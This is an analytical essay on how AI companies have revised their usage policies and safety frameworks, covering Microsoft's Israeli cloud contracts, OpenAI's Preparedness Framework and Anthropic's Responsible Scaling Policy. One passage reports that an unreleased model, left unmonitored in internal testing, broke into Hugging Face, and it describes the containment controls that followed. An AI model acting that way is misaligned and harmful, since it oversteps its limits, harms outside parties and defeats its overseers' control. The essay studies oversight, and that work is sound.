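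On August 6, 2025, The Guardian reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The system had reportedly operated since 2022 and captured millions of calls a day from Gaza and the West Bank. Intelligence sources told the newspaper that officers had used the calls to prepare airstrikes. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026) reports that leaked Microsoft documents mentioned 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data on servers in the Netherlands, though it was unclear how much of it belonged to Unit 8200.

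Microsoft had already investigated its work for the Israeli military. In May, after interviewing dozens of employees and examining documents, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had found "no evidence to date" that anyone had used its cloud or AI to target or harm people in Gaza. It said it could not see what customers did on their own servers or on other companies' clouds. But the recordings were reportedly on Microsoft's own cloud, so this limit does not explain why the first review missed them.

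On August 15 Microsoft announced a second review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling. On September 25, with the review still under way, the company told employees that it had "ceased and disabled a set of services" to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Smith wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting "elements of" The Guardian's report, including information about the ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands.

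### How Microsoft could enforce the rule

Microsoft said its standard terms prohibit the mass surveillance of civilians, but those words do not appear in its Acceptable Use Policy. The February 2025 edition, part of Microsoft's *For Online Services*, forbids using a service in a way the law prohibits or "to violate the rights of others". Microsoft's AI code more specifically bans "ongoing surveillance" of a person using their personal data without valid consent. But the code governs AI services, and storing a recording does not require AI, so Microsoft's objection to the storage seems to have rested on the policy's more general wording.

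Microsoft was able to act for several reasons, even though an Israeli official might well have argued that intercepting calls in wartime is lawful and violates nobody's rights.

The ministry was a Microsoft customer on ordinary commercial terms. Microsoft has not described any clause like "all lawful uses" that would have let the ministry judge its own conduct. Google and Amazon take part in Project Nimbus, but Microsoft does not.

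Microsoft's terms also let it act without first proving a violation in court. It may suspend a service over a violation of the policy, and it may limit access to its generative AI services if it has "a reasonable basis to believe" that a customer has broken the rules. According to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, the ministry had an opportunity to show that its use of the disabled services complied with the terms, so in practice much of the burden of proof fell on the customer.

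Microsoft could switch the services off because it ran the servers. Meta cannot switch off a Llama model that someone has downloaded, and Anthropic could not switch off the models it supplied to the Pentagon.

### What the reviewers could see

Microsoft says that neither its staff nor its outside reviewers opened the ministry's files, because it promises customers not to access their content in this type of investigation. The reviewers relied on business records, such as financial statements, internal documents and emails. Such records can show that a customer stores thousands of terabytes in the Netherlands and pays for AI services, but they are much less likely to show whether the files are intercepted calls or payslips.

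Smith thanked the Guardian and wrote that some of its sources had "information we could not access". Without them, Microsoft might still have been relying on its May 2025 finding. The promise of privacy is valuable, since a hospital would not want its cloud provider looking through patient records for signs of misuse. But because of that promise, Microsoft can enforce a rule against surveillance only when the evidence comes from somewhere other than the customer's data.

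The Decoder, citing the Israeli newspaper Globes, reports that Microsoft investigated whether its Israeli subsidiary had been open enough with headquarters about the ministry's use of Microsoft's systems. The subsidiary's head left in May 2026. That month EFF (2026) and four other groups asked Microsoft to publish its findings.

In the summary it published on June 4, Microsoft confirmed the September findings but did not say what the files contained or whether anyone had used them to choose targets. It also announced stricter checks before it signs national security contracts and an anonymous channel for employees to raise concerns. *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry* (Davies and Abraham, 2026) reports that the company will also change how it oversees employees who hold security clearances from foreign governments. These employees may know how a military uses Azure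 but be legally unable to tell their managers.

### What stayed in place

Microsoft disabled only specified subscriptions. Its terms let it suspend a service "only to the extent reasonably necessary", which protects customers from losing all their services over one violation. Its cybersecurity work for Israel continued, and in June 2026 the company said it provides the ministry with software, professional services, and cloud and AI services, "including language translation". Unit 8200 had reportedly used Azure to translate intercepted calls. If another unit translated intercepted calls with a subscription Microsoft had left active, the company might again depend on a leak to find out.

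The surveillance may also have continued. Intelligence sources told the Guardian that Unit 8200 planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud, according to a report reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the newspaper. EFF later wrote to Amazon about the company's human rights promises and said Amazon had not acknowledged an earlier request.

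Microsoft has not added an explicit ban on mass surveillance to its Acceptable Use Policy. It edited the policy on June 15, 2026, eleven days after publishing its summary, and *Summary of Changes* (2026) describes the edit as "for clarity". The autumn 2026 edition of *For Online Services* still forbids violating "the rights of others" but does not specify whether surveillance counts as a violation. This general wording was enough in 2025 because Microsoft chose to read it broadly, but other executives could read it more narrowly without changing the text.

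The ministry reportedly wants to renew its contract on a smaller scale at the end of 2026. Microsoft's terms generally stay fixed during a subscription, so a new ban would apply to the ministry soonest if Microsoft adopted it before the renewal.

On December 7, 2026, a coalition that includes Tech Justice Law (2026) sent Microsoft a second warning that its Israeli contracts may contribute to violations of international law. The same day, Zazoom's *Microsoft agevola la sorveglianza di Israele sui palestinesi* (2026), an Italian news digest, reported that two organisations had asked the Dutch privacy regulator to investigate Microsoft. The regulator might be able to demand evidence that Microsoft chose not to examine, but the recordings have reportedly left the Netherlands.

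## Harm and risk thresholds in safety frameworks

Microsoft's ban on violating "the rights of others", Google's clause on overall harm and OpenAI's 2024 rule against harming others all leave open what counts as harm. Companies are more exact in their safety frameworks, where they describe a dangerous ability, choose tests for it, and commit to certain steps if a model has it.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets one such threshold for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the level OpenAI calls High if it gives someone with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with what that person could do with the tools of 2021. OpenAI decides in advance which test scores suggest that a model has reached this level, then runs automated tests, for example on solving laboratory problems. It may then consult experts or commission laboratory studies.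 An internal committee weighs the evidence and OpenAI's leadership decides. If the model is High, the company may not release it until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that it is "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice".

A company may revise a threshold because it has learned that the old definition was poor, or because a model is about to meet the threshold and the company wants to avoid the duty that would follow. The timing of the revision helps to distinguish these motives. A company has little to gain by moving a threshold that none of its models is near, so the second motive is more plausible if a model was days from meeting it.

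This timing test can mislead, because people often notice a rule's flaws when they first have to apply it. It therefore helps to ask whether the revision loosened the rule, and whether the company's stated reason depends on anything it had only just learned.

### OpenAI's definition of severe harm

OpenAI's framework covers only abilities that could lead to "severe harm", which a footnote defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage that runs to hundreds of billions of dollars.

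OpenAI uses lower figures in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), which it published in May 2026 to show how it complies with new laws in California and the European Union. The document states that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the governance framework covers single incidents that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage.

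| Result of misusing a model | Severe harm in the 2025 framework? | Above the figures in the legal document? |
|---|---|---|
| An attack on hospital computers kills 200 patients | No | Yes |
| An attack on a port destroys $5 billion of equipment | No | Yes |
| An engineered disease kills 10,000 people | Yes | Yes |
| Propaganda swings an election but causes no deaths or damage | No | No |

OpenAI says that its other safety work deals with smaller harms, and that it set a high threshold so that the worst risks get enough attention. The threshold also applies to the total harm an ability could lead to, rather than the harm from one incident. A model that could help attack one port could probably help attack fifty, which might well bring the total damage into the hundreds of billions of dollars. But the framework does not require OpenAI to hold back a model because of an ability that could never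 lead to harm on that scale.

Besides being large enough, the harm must be plausible, measurable, new compared with what people could do without advanced AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Online fraud might cost hundreds of billions of dollars over a decade and still fail the last two criteria, because people already commit fraud without advanced AI and banks can refund some of the losses.

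### Persuasion, and the clause on rivals

In the first version of the framework, from December 2023, OpenAI also tracked persuasion. A model would have reached the top level, Critical, if it could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their natural interest.

OpenAI dropped persuasion as a risk category on April 15, 2025. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company would no longer assess models for this risk before releasing them. It would instead rely on its guidelines for model behavior, its ban on using its tools for political campaigns and lobbying, and its investigations of influence operations. The last two mostly work after a model is released. Under the 2023 framework, OpenAI might have had to hold back a very persuasive model, but now it can release the model and close the accounts of people who misuse it.

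OpenAI said that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" and that many of them need solutions from society as a whole. This argument has some merit, because propaganda usually works slowly and alongside other causes, which makes it hard to attribute thousands of deaths to it. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found the argument "entirely unpersuasive" and objected that OpenAI was considering only mundane and reversible harms. A model at the old Critical level could presumably convince people that it was not dangerously persuasive, which would make the harm hard to notice, let alone reverse.

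The explanation is also incomplete. Failing the five criteria explains why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, but not why it left persuasion out of the "research categories" it created in the same revision. Those categories are for abilities that do not meet the criteria but could still contribute to severe harm, and OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons there.

The timing gives some support to the explanation that OpenAI dropped the persuasion category because keeping it could have blocked releases or added work. In December 2024 OpenAI had rated its o1 model "medium" for persuasion, one level below High, and under the 2023 framework it could not release a model that remained High after safeguards. OpenAI also wrote in the 2025 text that it was releasing models more often and needed tests that could keep up, so having one category fewer would save work. But it reorganised the whole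 list by the same criteria, which suggests a general rethink. The first explanation would be much stronger if test results showed that the models OpenAI was then developing were about to reach High for persuasion.

OpenAI also added a clause that lets it adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also publicly acknowledge the adjustment and remain more protective than the other developer.

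OpenAI has a fair reason for the clause that lets it relax its safeguards after a rival's release. If a rival releases a model that will coach a novice through making a known toxin, OpenAI's filters prevent less harm than before, because the novice can use the other model. But if the rival's model has no safeguards, almost any safeguard OpenAI keeps is "more protective", so the main limit is OpenAI's own judgment of the overall risk.

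The timing is less suspicious here. OpenAI wrote that its models were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology and cybersecurity, even without safeguards, so it did not need the clause to release them. But it also wrote that it was "on the cusp" of models that would pose such risks, so it could foresee the burden of its safeguard requirements.

### Astra and the 2026 rewriting

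The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had not written that standard in April 2025 but expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level.

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said that its unreleased model Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity, and it paused some of its work on the model (The Straits Times, *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns*, 2026). On August 18, Axios reported that the company would rewrite its safety framework. OpenAI's reason was that most of the text dated from December 2023 and no longer fitted the systems it was building, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), which cites the Axios report.

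In *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, OpenAI classified its Astra model as Critical under its existing framework, meaning that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI had still not finished its new framework on September 28, when it wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was "working on a framework to codify these practices".

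By the timing test alone, this looks like a company changing a rule because a model had reached it. But the changes OpenAI made in practice were costly ones:

- New monitoring, which checks everything the most capable models produce in certain kinds of training, adds about 20% to the computing needed.
- OpenAI paused about two weeks of training on models meant for release, and put its largest planned training run on hold, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses*.

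During internal testing, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was not monitoring the model because, its chief scientist said, the company had underestimated what the model could do. A framework that applies mostly at release offers little protection against harm a model causes before then.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) sets out safeguards for three stages: research, use inside the company, and public release. The company trains its models without an internet connection and automatically stops a job if monitoring detects that a model has got online, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Staff can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds.

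These measures apply earlier than most of the 2025 framework's duties, but OpenAI's post describes them without committing the company to stop if it can't carry them out. The best evidence about OpenAI's motives will be whether the rewritten framework keeps the duty to "halt further development". Keeping it and adding the new controls would show that OpenAI has learned from the breach, while replacing it with the controls would make cost a much better explanation. Even the existing duty is weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI sets the standard for ending the halt.

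### Anthropic's policy up to May 2025

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with protections for increasingly dangerous models. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level.

Some early revisions followed failures to comply. Anthropic (2026) reports on its policy updates page that it finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. In October 2024 it extended the deadline to six months, saying that the shorter one forced its teams to test often instead of thoroughly. The original deadline seems to have been both hard to meet and a poor rule, partly because of the burden it put on testing. Anthropic published the failure alongside the revision, which makes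 the change fairly easy to judge.

In its next revision, on March 31, 2025, Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each level by the time it developed models at the level below. It promised instead to review its thresholds whenever it upgraded its protections, explaining in the policy's changelog that dangerous abilities do not come in neat levels. On its updates page, Anthropic called the changes "minor updates" and mentioned the new promise but not the one it replaced. The old promise was about to matter, because Anthropic was less than two months from releasing a model with third-level protections. However, Anthropic also added a threshold for biological and other weapons that went beyond the third level, so it had done at least part of what it had promised.

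On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed ASL-3, its third-level security standard, so that it required protection against fewer kinds of potential model thieves. The standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but a new footnote excludes all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. After the change, the standard no longer required protection against theft by a skilled engineer who planned to sell a copy of the model, or by a junior employee whom a foreign government was blackmailing.

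Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections. The updates page calls the change "a minor revision".

Anthropic's changelog gives a substantive reason. ASL-3 is mainly meant to stop large numbers of people from using an unguarded model to make weapons. Anthropic considers such misuse more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft, and few employees could steal a model anyway. The weakness in this argument is that a thief could put the model online, and the company couldn't recall it once thousands of people had downloaded it, whereas it can often fix a jailbreak.

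The reason also does not depend on anything Anthropic learned that May, so the company could have made the same argument on March 31, when it last revised the policy, or in 2023. This counts against the explanation that Anthropic changed the policy because it had learned something new, though not decisively, because a security team preparing to meet a standard would naturally look harder at what the standard demanded. Internal records could settle the matter. Anthropic probably believed its argument if the security team had proposed the exclusion months earlier. But if the team had just reported that it could not stop such insiders in time for the release, the change let Anthropic release the model without breaking its policy.

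### The commitment to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the version with the new footnote, still opened by describing itself as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protections. Anthropic replaced that commitment on February 24, 2026.

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 8, separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

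Anthropic still commits to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good. Neither commitment applies in a close race with one careless competitor. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases but does not promise to.

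OpenAI keeps its requirements unless it can show that a rival has released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, so they still apply when nobody knows what competitors are doing. Anthropic has no duty to pause in that situation, because its duty applies only if it can show that its rivals are behind or careful.

Anthropic argues that pausing alone could reduce its influence and leave the world less safe, not that the old commitment was badly defined. MarketNews' *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a Russian summary of Anthropic's announcement, adds that the company had found the thresholds vaguer than it expected, regulation slow, and the highest levels of protection almost impossible to achieve alone. Anthropic did learn from experience, but much of what it learned is that keeping the commitment would require significant sacrifices.

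On February 10, two weeks before it rewrote its policy, Anthropic reported that its latest model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out confidently was "becoming increasingly difficult". It wrote in the new policy that the situation it feared, where it paused and others did not, "has not yet arisen". So Anthropic gave up the commitment before it had to pause, while its models were getting close to one of the thresholds.

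In return, Anthropic now publishes risk reports every three to six months. If a decision to go ahead depends heavily on risks that rivals are already creating, Anthropic's board and a separate oversight trust must approve the report. Anthropic must also explain how its safeguards compare with its competitors'. These disclosures give outsiders more information than the old policy did, but they do not replace a duty to stop.

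The definition of "highly capable" has also changed since February. Anthropic clarified it in April and revised it in July, when it decided that a model would not cross the threshold by keeping AI progress steady, even if progress would otherwise have slowed sharply. The company says it wants to capture the start of rapid self-improvement and has found this hard to define, which is believable given the repeated changes. But under the July revision, the commitments to delay may apply later than they would under a broader definition.

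### Two thresholds for biological weapons

Anthropic's current policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. Anthropic must then maintain protections at least as strong as those of ASL-3, including filters and security controls.

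The higher threshold covers new weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A model reaches it if it can stand in for one of the world's leading specialists, of whom there are perhaps a few hundred. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and several recent PhDs that would have had to recruit such a specialist if only 2023's AI existed. The model crosses the threshold if it lets the team design and use the weapon without the specialist, but not if it halves the project's length and the team still needs one.

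For a model above this threshold, Anthropic plans to extend protections of at least ASL-3 strength to more uses, identify the most worrying routes to a weapon, and share recommendations with policymakers. It recommends that developers across the industry go further and make a strong argument that even well-funded groups would be unlikely to steal such a model or reliably get around its safeguards. Anthropic does not promise to meet that standard itself. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model that helps an expert develop a comparable new threat is classified as Critical, so OpenAI would have to halt development until it had specified suitable safeguards.

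Anthropic revised the higher threshold on May 26, 2026, and the only reason in its changelog is "to better track the threat model of concern". In March 2025, Anthropic had described the threshold as covering models that could "substantially uplift" the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. The current wording is broader because it also covers private groups. But it refers to replacing a specialist, which is harder than providing substantial help, so a model may need to be more capable to reach the threshold.

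Anthropic explained the revision in only one line of a changelog, and the dates alone cannot show whether it had learned something about weapons or wanted more leeway for its next model. It could answer this by assessing the same models under the wording from before and after May 26. If no model's classification changed, the revision did not reduce anyone's protection at the time. If a model had crossed the old threshold but not the new one, Anthropic would need to give a much better explanation.

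## How the revisions compare

Several other revisions came with explanations as brief as Anthropic's line on biological weapons. The table classifies 22 revisions at six companies by whether the company deleted the limit, added a qualifier, replaced a specific rule with a general standard, tied the limit to current law, made an exception, moved the limit to a less public document, or widened it. "Reach" means the range of uses that the limit forbids or restricts. IBM is not in the table because it never rewrote its 2020 letter on facial recognition.

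| Limit | Date | What the company did | Reach | How the company described it | Who noticed, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon: police use of facial recognition | May 2021 | Widening: made the pause indefinite | Grew | No explanation | Amazon announced it |
| OpenAI: "military and warfare" | January 10, 2024 | Deletion | Shrank | "clearer" | The Intercept, after two days |
| OpenAI: high risk of physical harm | January 10, 2024 | General standard: do not harm "yourself or others" | Mixed | "clearer" | The Intercept, after two days |
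| Meta: military use of Llama | November 2024 | Exception, outside the licence | Shrank | Helping America lead in AI | Meta announced it; reporters noticed the conflict with the licence |
| Google: weapons and surveillance | February 4, 2025 | Deletion | Shrank | "updates" | Journalists, within hours |
| Google: international law and human rights | February 4, 2025 | General standard | Shrank | "updates" | Journalists, within hours |
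| Microsoft: facial recognition for US police | By April 2025 | Qualifier: "state or local" | Shrank | Removed "redundancies" | Shows only in a comparison of texts |
| OpenAI: persuasion | April 15, 2025 | Deletion | Shrank | Did not fit the criteria | OpenAI announced it |
| Anthropic: theft by insiders | May 14, 2025 | Qualifier: leaves out more insiders | Shrank | "a minor revision" | Anthropic announced it |
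| Anthropic: police use | September 15, 2025 | Deletion of the general ban | Shrank | No change in what is allowed | Shows only in a comparison of texts |
| Anthropic: weapons | September 15, 2025 | Widening: names more types | Grew | Not mentioned | The Verge, by comparing texts |
| OpenAI: weapons and national security | October 29, 2025 | Widening: adds procurement and prior approval | Grew | "a universal set of policies" | Shows only in a comparison of texts |
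| Anthropic: military cyber operations | By January 2026 | Exception, in a private contract | Shrank | None | Axios reported the plan in October 2025 |
| Anthropic: promise to pause | February 24, 2026 | Qualifier: depends on rivals | Shrank | Cannot commit to it alone | Anthropic announced it |
| OpenAI: autonomous weapons, Pentagon contract | February 28, 2026 | Reference to current law and policy | Shrank | "more guardrails" than earlier deals | Critics, within days |
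| OpenAI: surveillance, Pentagon contract | March 2, 2026 | Widening, with the qualifier "intentionally" | Grew | "as clear as possible" | OpenAI announced it |
| Google: mass surveillance and autonomous weapons | April 27, 2026 | Transfer to a classified contract | Mixed | In line with a "consensus" | The Information, the next day |
| OpenAI: "defensive" military work | July 8, 2026 | General standard: human judgment and accountability | Shrank | "an evolution in our approach" | OpenAI announced it |
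| Anthropic: weapons and tracking | November 12, 2026 | Widening | Grew | Mostly clarification | Anthropic announced it 35 days ahead |
| Anthropic: targeting of voters | November 12, 2026 | Deletion | Shrank | "Refocusing" | Rijo, on the day it took effect |
| OpenAI: police use | November 20, 2026 | Widening: adds prior approval | Grew | "approval requirements" | OpenAI announced it 30 days ahead |
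| OpenAI: weapons and other bans | November 20, 2026 | Exception for chosen partners | Shrank | Not mentioned | Shows only in a comparison of texts |

Fourteen of these limits shrank, six grew, and two changed in both directions. Google's classified agreement is one of the mixed cases because it reportedly mentions two subjects that the 2025 principles left out, but in weaker terms than the 2018 list.

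Companies often loosened one limit and tightened another on the same day. OpenAI and Anthropic both did so in November 2026, so neither company's policy became simply stricter or looser.

### A biased sample

Fourteen of these 22 changes weakened the rules, but that share is not a reliable estimate of how often AI companies do this. Most of the changes made the news, and reporters have more reason to write about a dropped weapons ban than a new one.

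ConductAtlas (2026), which monitors OpenAI's usage policy automatically, logged two changes on dates for which OpenAI's own changelog has no entry. The first, on May 23, 2026, affected only the page's language menu. The second, on June 25, changed one sentence out of 34. It may have been trivial too, but someone who relied on the changelog would not know it had happened.

The dates are also less exact than they look. A copy of OpenAI's policy printed on October 3, 2025 already contains the rule on automated decisions from the October 29 edition. OpenAI may have posted the new text in advance or written that rule earlier in the year.

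The sample probably makes the more open companies look worse. OpenAI and Anthropic account for 16 of the 22 rows, partly because both link to earlier editions of their usage policies. A company that kept no old copies of its rules would give outsiders much less to compare.

Contracts are the biggest gap in this comparison. Only four rows cover Pentagon contracts, and much of the evidence for them comes from unnamed sources, a court case and extracts that one party chose to publish. In March, The Intercept (2026) called what OpenAI had released "only snippets". Built In's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon* reports that Google's terms resemble those in the Pentagon's deals with OpenAI and xAI, so there may well be similar exceptions that outsiders haven't read. A customer has little reason to negotiate for stricter limits on itself, so these unseen contracts probably loosen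 public rules more often than they tighten them.

### Headings that stayed, and "clarifications"

In at least six of the fourteen cases where a company narrowed a limit, the wording of the limit's label or main sentence stayed the same or nearly the same. The six are Meta's military ban, OpenAI's weapons ban, OpenAI's red line on autonomous weapons, Microsoft's rule on police, Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard, and Anthropic's public rules on hacking.

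In all six, the company used an exception, a qualifier or a reference to law. A deletion is easier to spot than any of these because the heading often disappears with the rule. Anyone who remembered Google's list of "applications we will not pursue" could see that it was gone, but finding "state or local" in Microsoft's code requires comparing the versions sentence by sentence. Tiku and De Vynck (2025) noted in *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* that the list was still on Google's page on January 30, so journalists reported its removal within five days.

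A heading can also be narrower than the text below it. The heading of Anthropic's 2024 section on weapons referred only to "Illegal or Highly Regulated Weapons or Goods", but the section banned designing any weapon. The current heading, "Do Not Develop or Design Weapons", fits its section better.

Companies described five of the 22 changes as making something clearer. Two of the five narrowed a limit, two expanded one, and one did both, so a reader can infer almost nothing from the description. Some of the changes did clarify existing rules. In its *Usage policy update* (2025), Anthropic said it was "clarifying" that its requirements for high-risk uses, such as review by a qualified person, apply to consumer products and not to dealings between businesses. The 2024 policy had already limited the review requirement mostly to material for consumers and the public, although the requirement also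 covered decisions about individuals.

OpenAI used to be blunter about loosening its rules. In its changelog for October 2022, it wrote that developers "no longer need to wait for approval" if they comply with its policies, and the next entry begins, "We no longer require you to register your applications". Three of the four entries since January 2024 use some form of "clear" or "clarify". In the older style, OpenAI would have said roughly that it no longer prohibits military use, except for weapons.

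### How quiet were the changes?

Journalists often write that a company changed its rules "quietly", a word that can describe quite different conduct. The Intercept and Palazzolo's *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You* both used it for OpenAI's January 2024 revision.

Only two of the 22 changes had no announcement, and both were in contracts: Anthropic's exception for military cyber operations and Google's classified agreement. After the news was out, Google confirmed that it had amended its Pentagon contract, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026).

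In at least eight cases, a company announced a revision but left the relevant change out of its summary. When OpenAI deleted "military and warfare", its changelog recorded an update that day but did not mention the deletion. Company summaries also omitted Google's 2025 deletions and OpenAI's new power to exempt partners. It is fair to say that the companies made these changes "quietly", in the sense that they did not draw attention to them, but they did not hide the new wording, which was public.

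An incomplete summary is weak evidence that a company wanted to hide something, since Anthropic's 2025 summary also left out a stricter rule on weapons.

The companies made other changes openly. Anthropic argued publicly for giving up its promise to pause. OpenAI wrote in its July 2026 principles that they did not rule out offensive operations, and attributed the "evolution in our approach" to changes in AI capabilities, safeguards and threats.

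A company can also be open about one change and misleading about another in the same post. In August 2025 Anthropic explained that it was relaxing its broad ban on political content because the ban had got in the way of policy research, civic education and political writing. Under the next heading, it made the misleading claim that its police rules had not changed.

### From new wording to new business

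Google deleted its limits in February 2025 and reached its classified agreement about fifteen months later, in April 2026. OpenAI deleted its military ban in January 2024 and received its $200 million Pentagon contract about seventeen months later, in June 2025. These intervals do not show whether either company changed its rules with a deal already in mind, because their length depends heavily on which deal one counts.

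| Change | Deal | When the deal came |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January 2024 | DARPA's cybersecurity contest | Five months before the change |
| OpenAI, January 2024 | Anduril partnership | About eleven months after |
| OpenAI, January 2024 | $200 million Pentagon contract | About seventeen months after |
| OpenAI, January 2024 | Classified Pentagon agreement | More than two years after |
| Google, February 2025 | Project Nimbus | Before the change |
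| Google, February 2025 | Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million | Later the same year |
| Google, February 2025 | Classified Pentagon agreement | About fifteen months after |

eWeek reports that Google's deal for classified access amended its earlier Pentagon agreement, so the two deals are one contract at two stages. Google's interval is much shorter if counted from the first stage.

In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. OpenAI had dropped its military ban the year before and Google had dropped its limits only months before, while Anthropic had no general ban on military work. The timing of the contracts probably depended more on when the Pentagon was buying than on when any company made its plans.

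It is not even certain that Google needed to change its principles first, since it took on Project Nimbus under the old ones.

The companies' statements at the time are better evidence of their intentions than how soon contracts followed. OpenAI said it wanted to discuss national security work, which shows that its revision was partly meant to allow such work, regardless of when the first contract came.

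OpenAI and Google had already revised their rules when they signed their later Pentagon deals, so critics could no longer cite OpenAI's published ban on military work or Google's old exclusions. They had to argue that the deals themselves were wrong.

### The case for revising the rules

Companies wrote some of these rules before they knew what customers would ask for, and used vague terms such as Google's "internationally accepted norms". A published rule may also have little effect if the company does not enforce it. The Intercept reported in 2023 that OpenAI would not say whether it would enforce its military ban.

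The natural way to fix a vague rule is to make it more exact. Anthropic did this when it added targeting software to its weapons clause, and OpenAI did it when it added purchased data to its surveillance clause. Google instead replaced its principles with vaguer ones, promising "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" (Jersey Evening Post, 2025).

OpenAI's spokesperson defended general standards, calling the principle "Don't harm others" "broad yet easily grasped". Such standards suit ordinary users, who will not study a long list, but the old ban on "military and warfare" was easy to grasp too. Heidy Khlaaf, then at the security firm Trail of Bits, told The Intercept that the old policy clearly stated what OpenAI disallowed, while the new one emphasised flexibility and compliance with the law. She pointed out that weapons development and warfare are lawful "to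 various extents", so a customer who only has to obey the law can do a good deal of both.

Models, laws and threats have also changed. Anthropic says its 2026 policy needed new examples because Claude had taken on longer and more independent work over the previous year. The law firm Baker Donelson links OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 revisions to their rules on professional advice to new state laws, such as California's law on AI-generated messages to patients. Drones now threaten soldiers in ways that few people writing rules in 2018 would have planned for.

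Changes in what AI models can do don't all favour looser rules. A limit on surveillance is more useful now that models can analyse purchased records in bulk. More reliable models would weaken one objection to autonomous weapons, and a company could reasonably cite that improvement as a reason to relax its limit on them. Google cited no such improvement when it deleted its weapons clause.

The strongest argument for revision is that companies lack a democratic mandate to decide how governments use AI. OpenAI writes in its July principles that "accountable democratic institutions" should make those decisions, rather than "a small group of private actors". It argues that decisions about force and privacy belong to governments, as long as they answer to their publics and respect the rule of law. This is a good reason for a company not to judge individual military operations, since executives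 like Sam Altman and Dario Amodei were not elected to choose a country's air strikes.

The democratic objection is a weaker reason to drop a published limit, because a company that refuses to sell its model for some purpose leaves the government free to buy another, as long as other suppliers are willing. If every capable supplier refused, their limits would come much closer to a veto, and the objection would be stronger.

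When a company removes a limit and Congress has passed no law on the subject, the Pentagon's own policies and lawyers, rather than voters, largely determine what is allowed. OpenAI partly accepts this point. It writes that legal and oversight frameworks may sometimes need to change "before deployment is appropriate", and that companies should not deploy powerful AI where "no appropriate actor can meaningfully oversee" its use. It also refuses to support mass domestic surveillance by any government, elected or not.

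The case for revision therefore justifies loosening some rules as well as tightening others. Anthropic had good reason to let a volunteer write a campaign leaflet with Claude, and a company can sensibly leave decisions about particular operations to a government while keeping limits on what it sells. But none of these arguments justifies a misleading summary of the changes. A company that thinks the threats have changed, or that elected officials should decide, can say so when it changes the rule. OpenAI did this in July 2026 but not in its January 2024 changelog.

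## Wording that resists reinterpretation

A rule can come to forbid less, even if its text stays the same, when the people who apply it start to read its words differently. Careful drafting makes this harder, but legal theory gives good reasons to think no drafting can rule it out.

### Vehicles in the park

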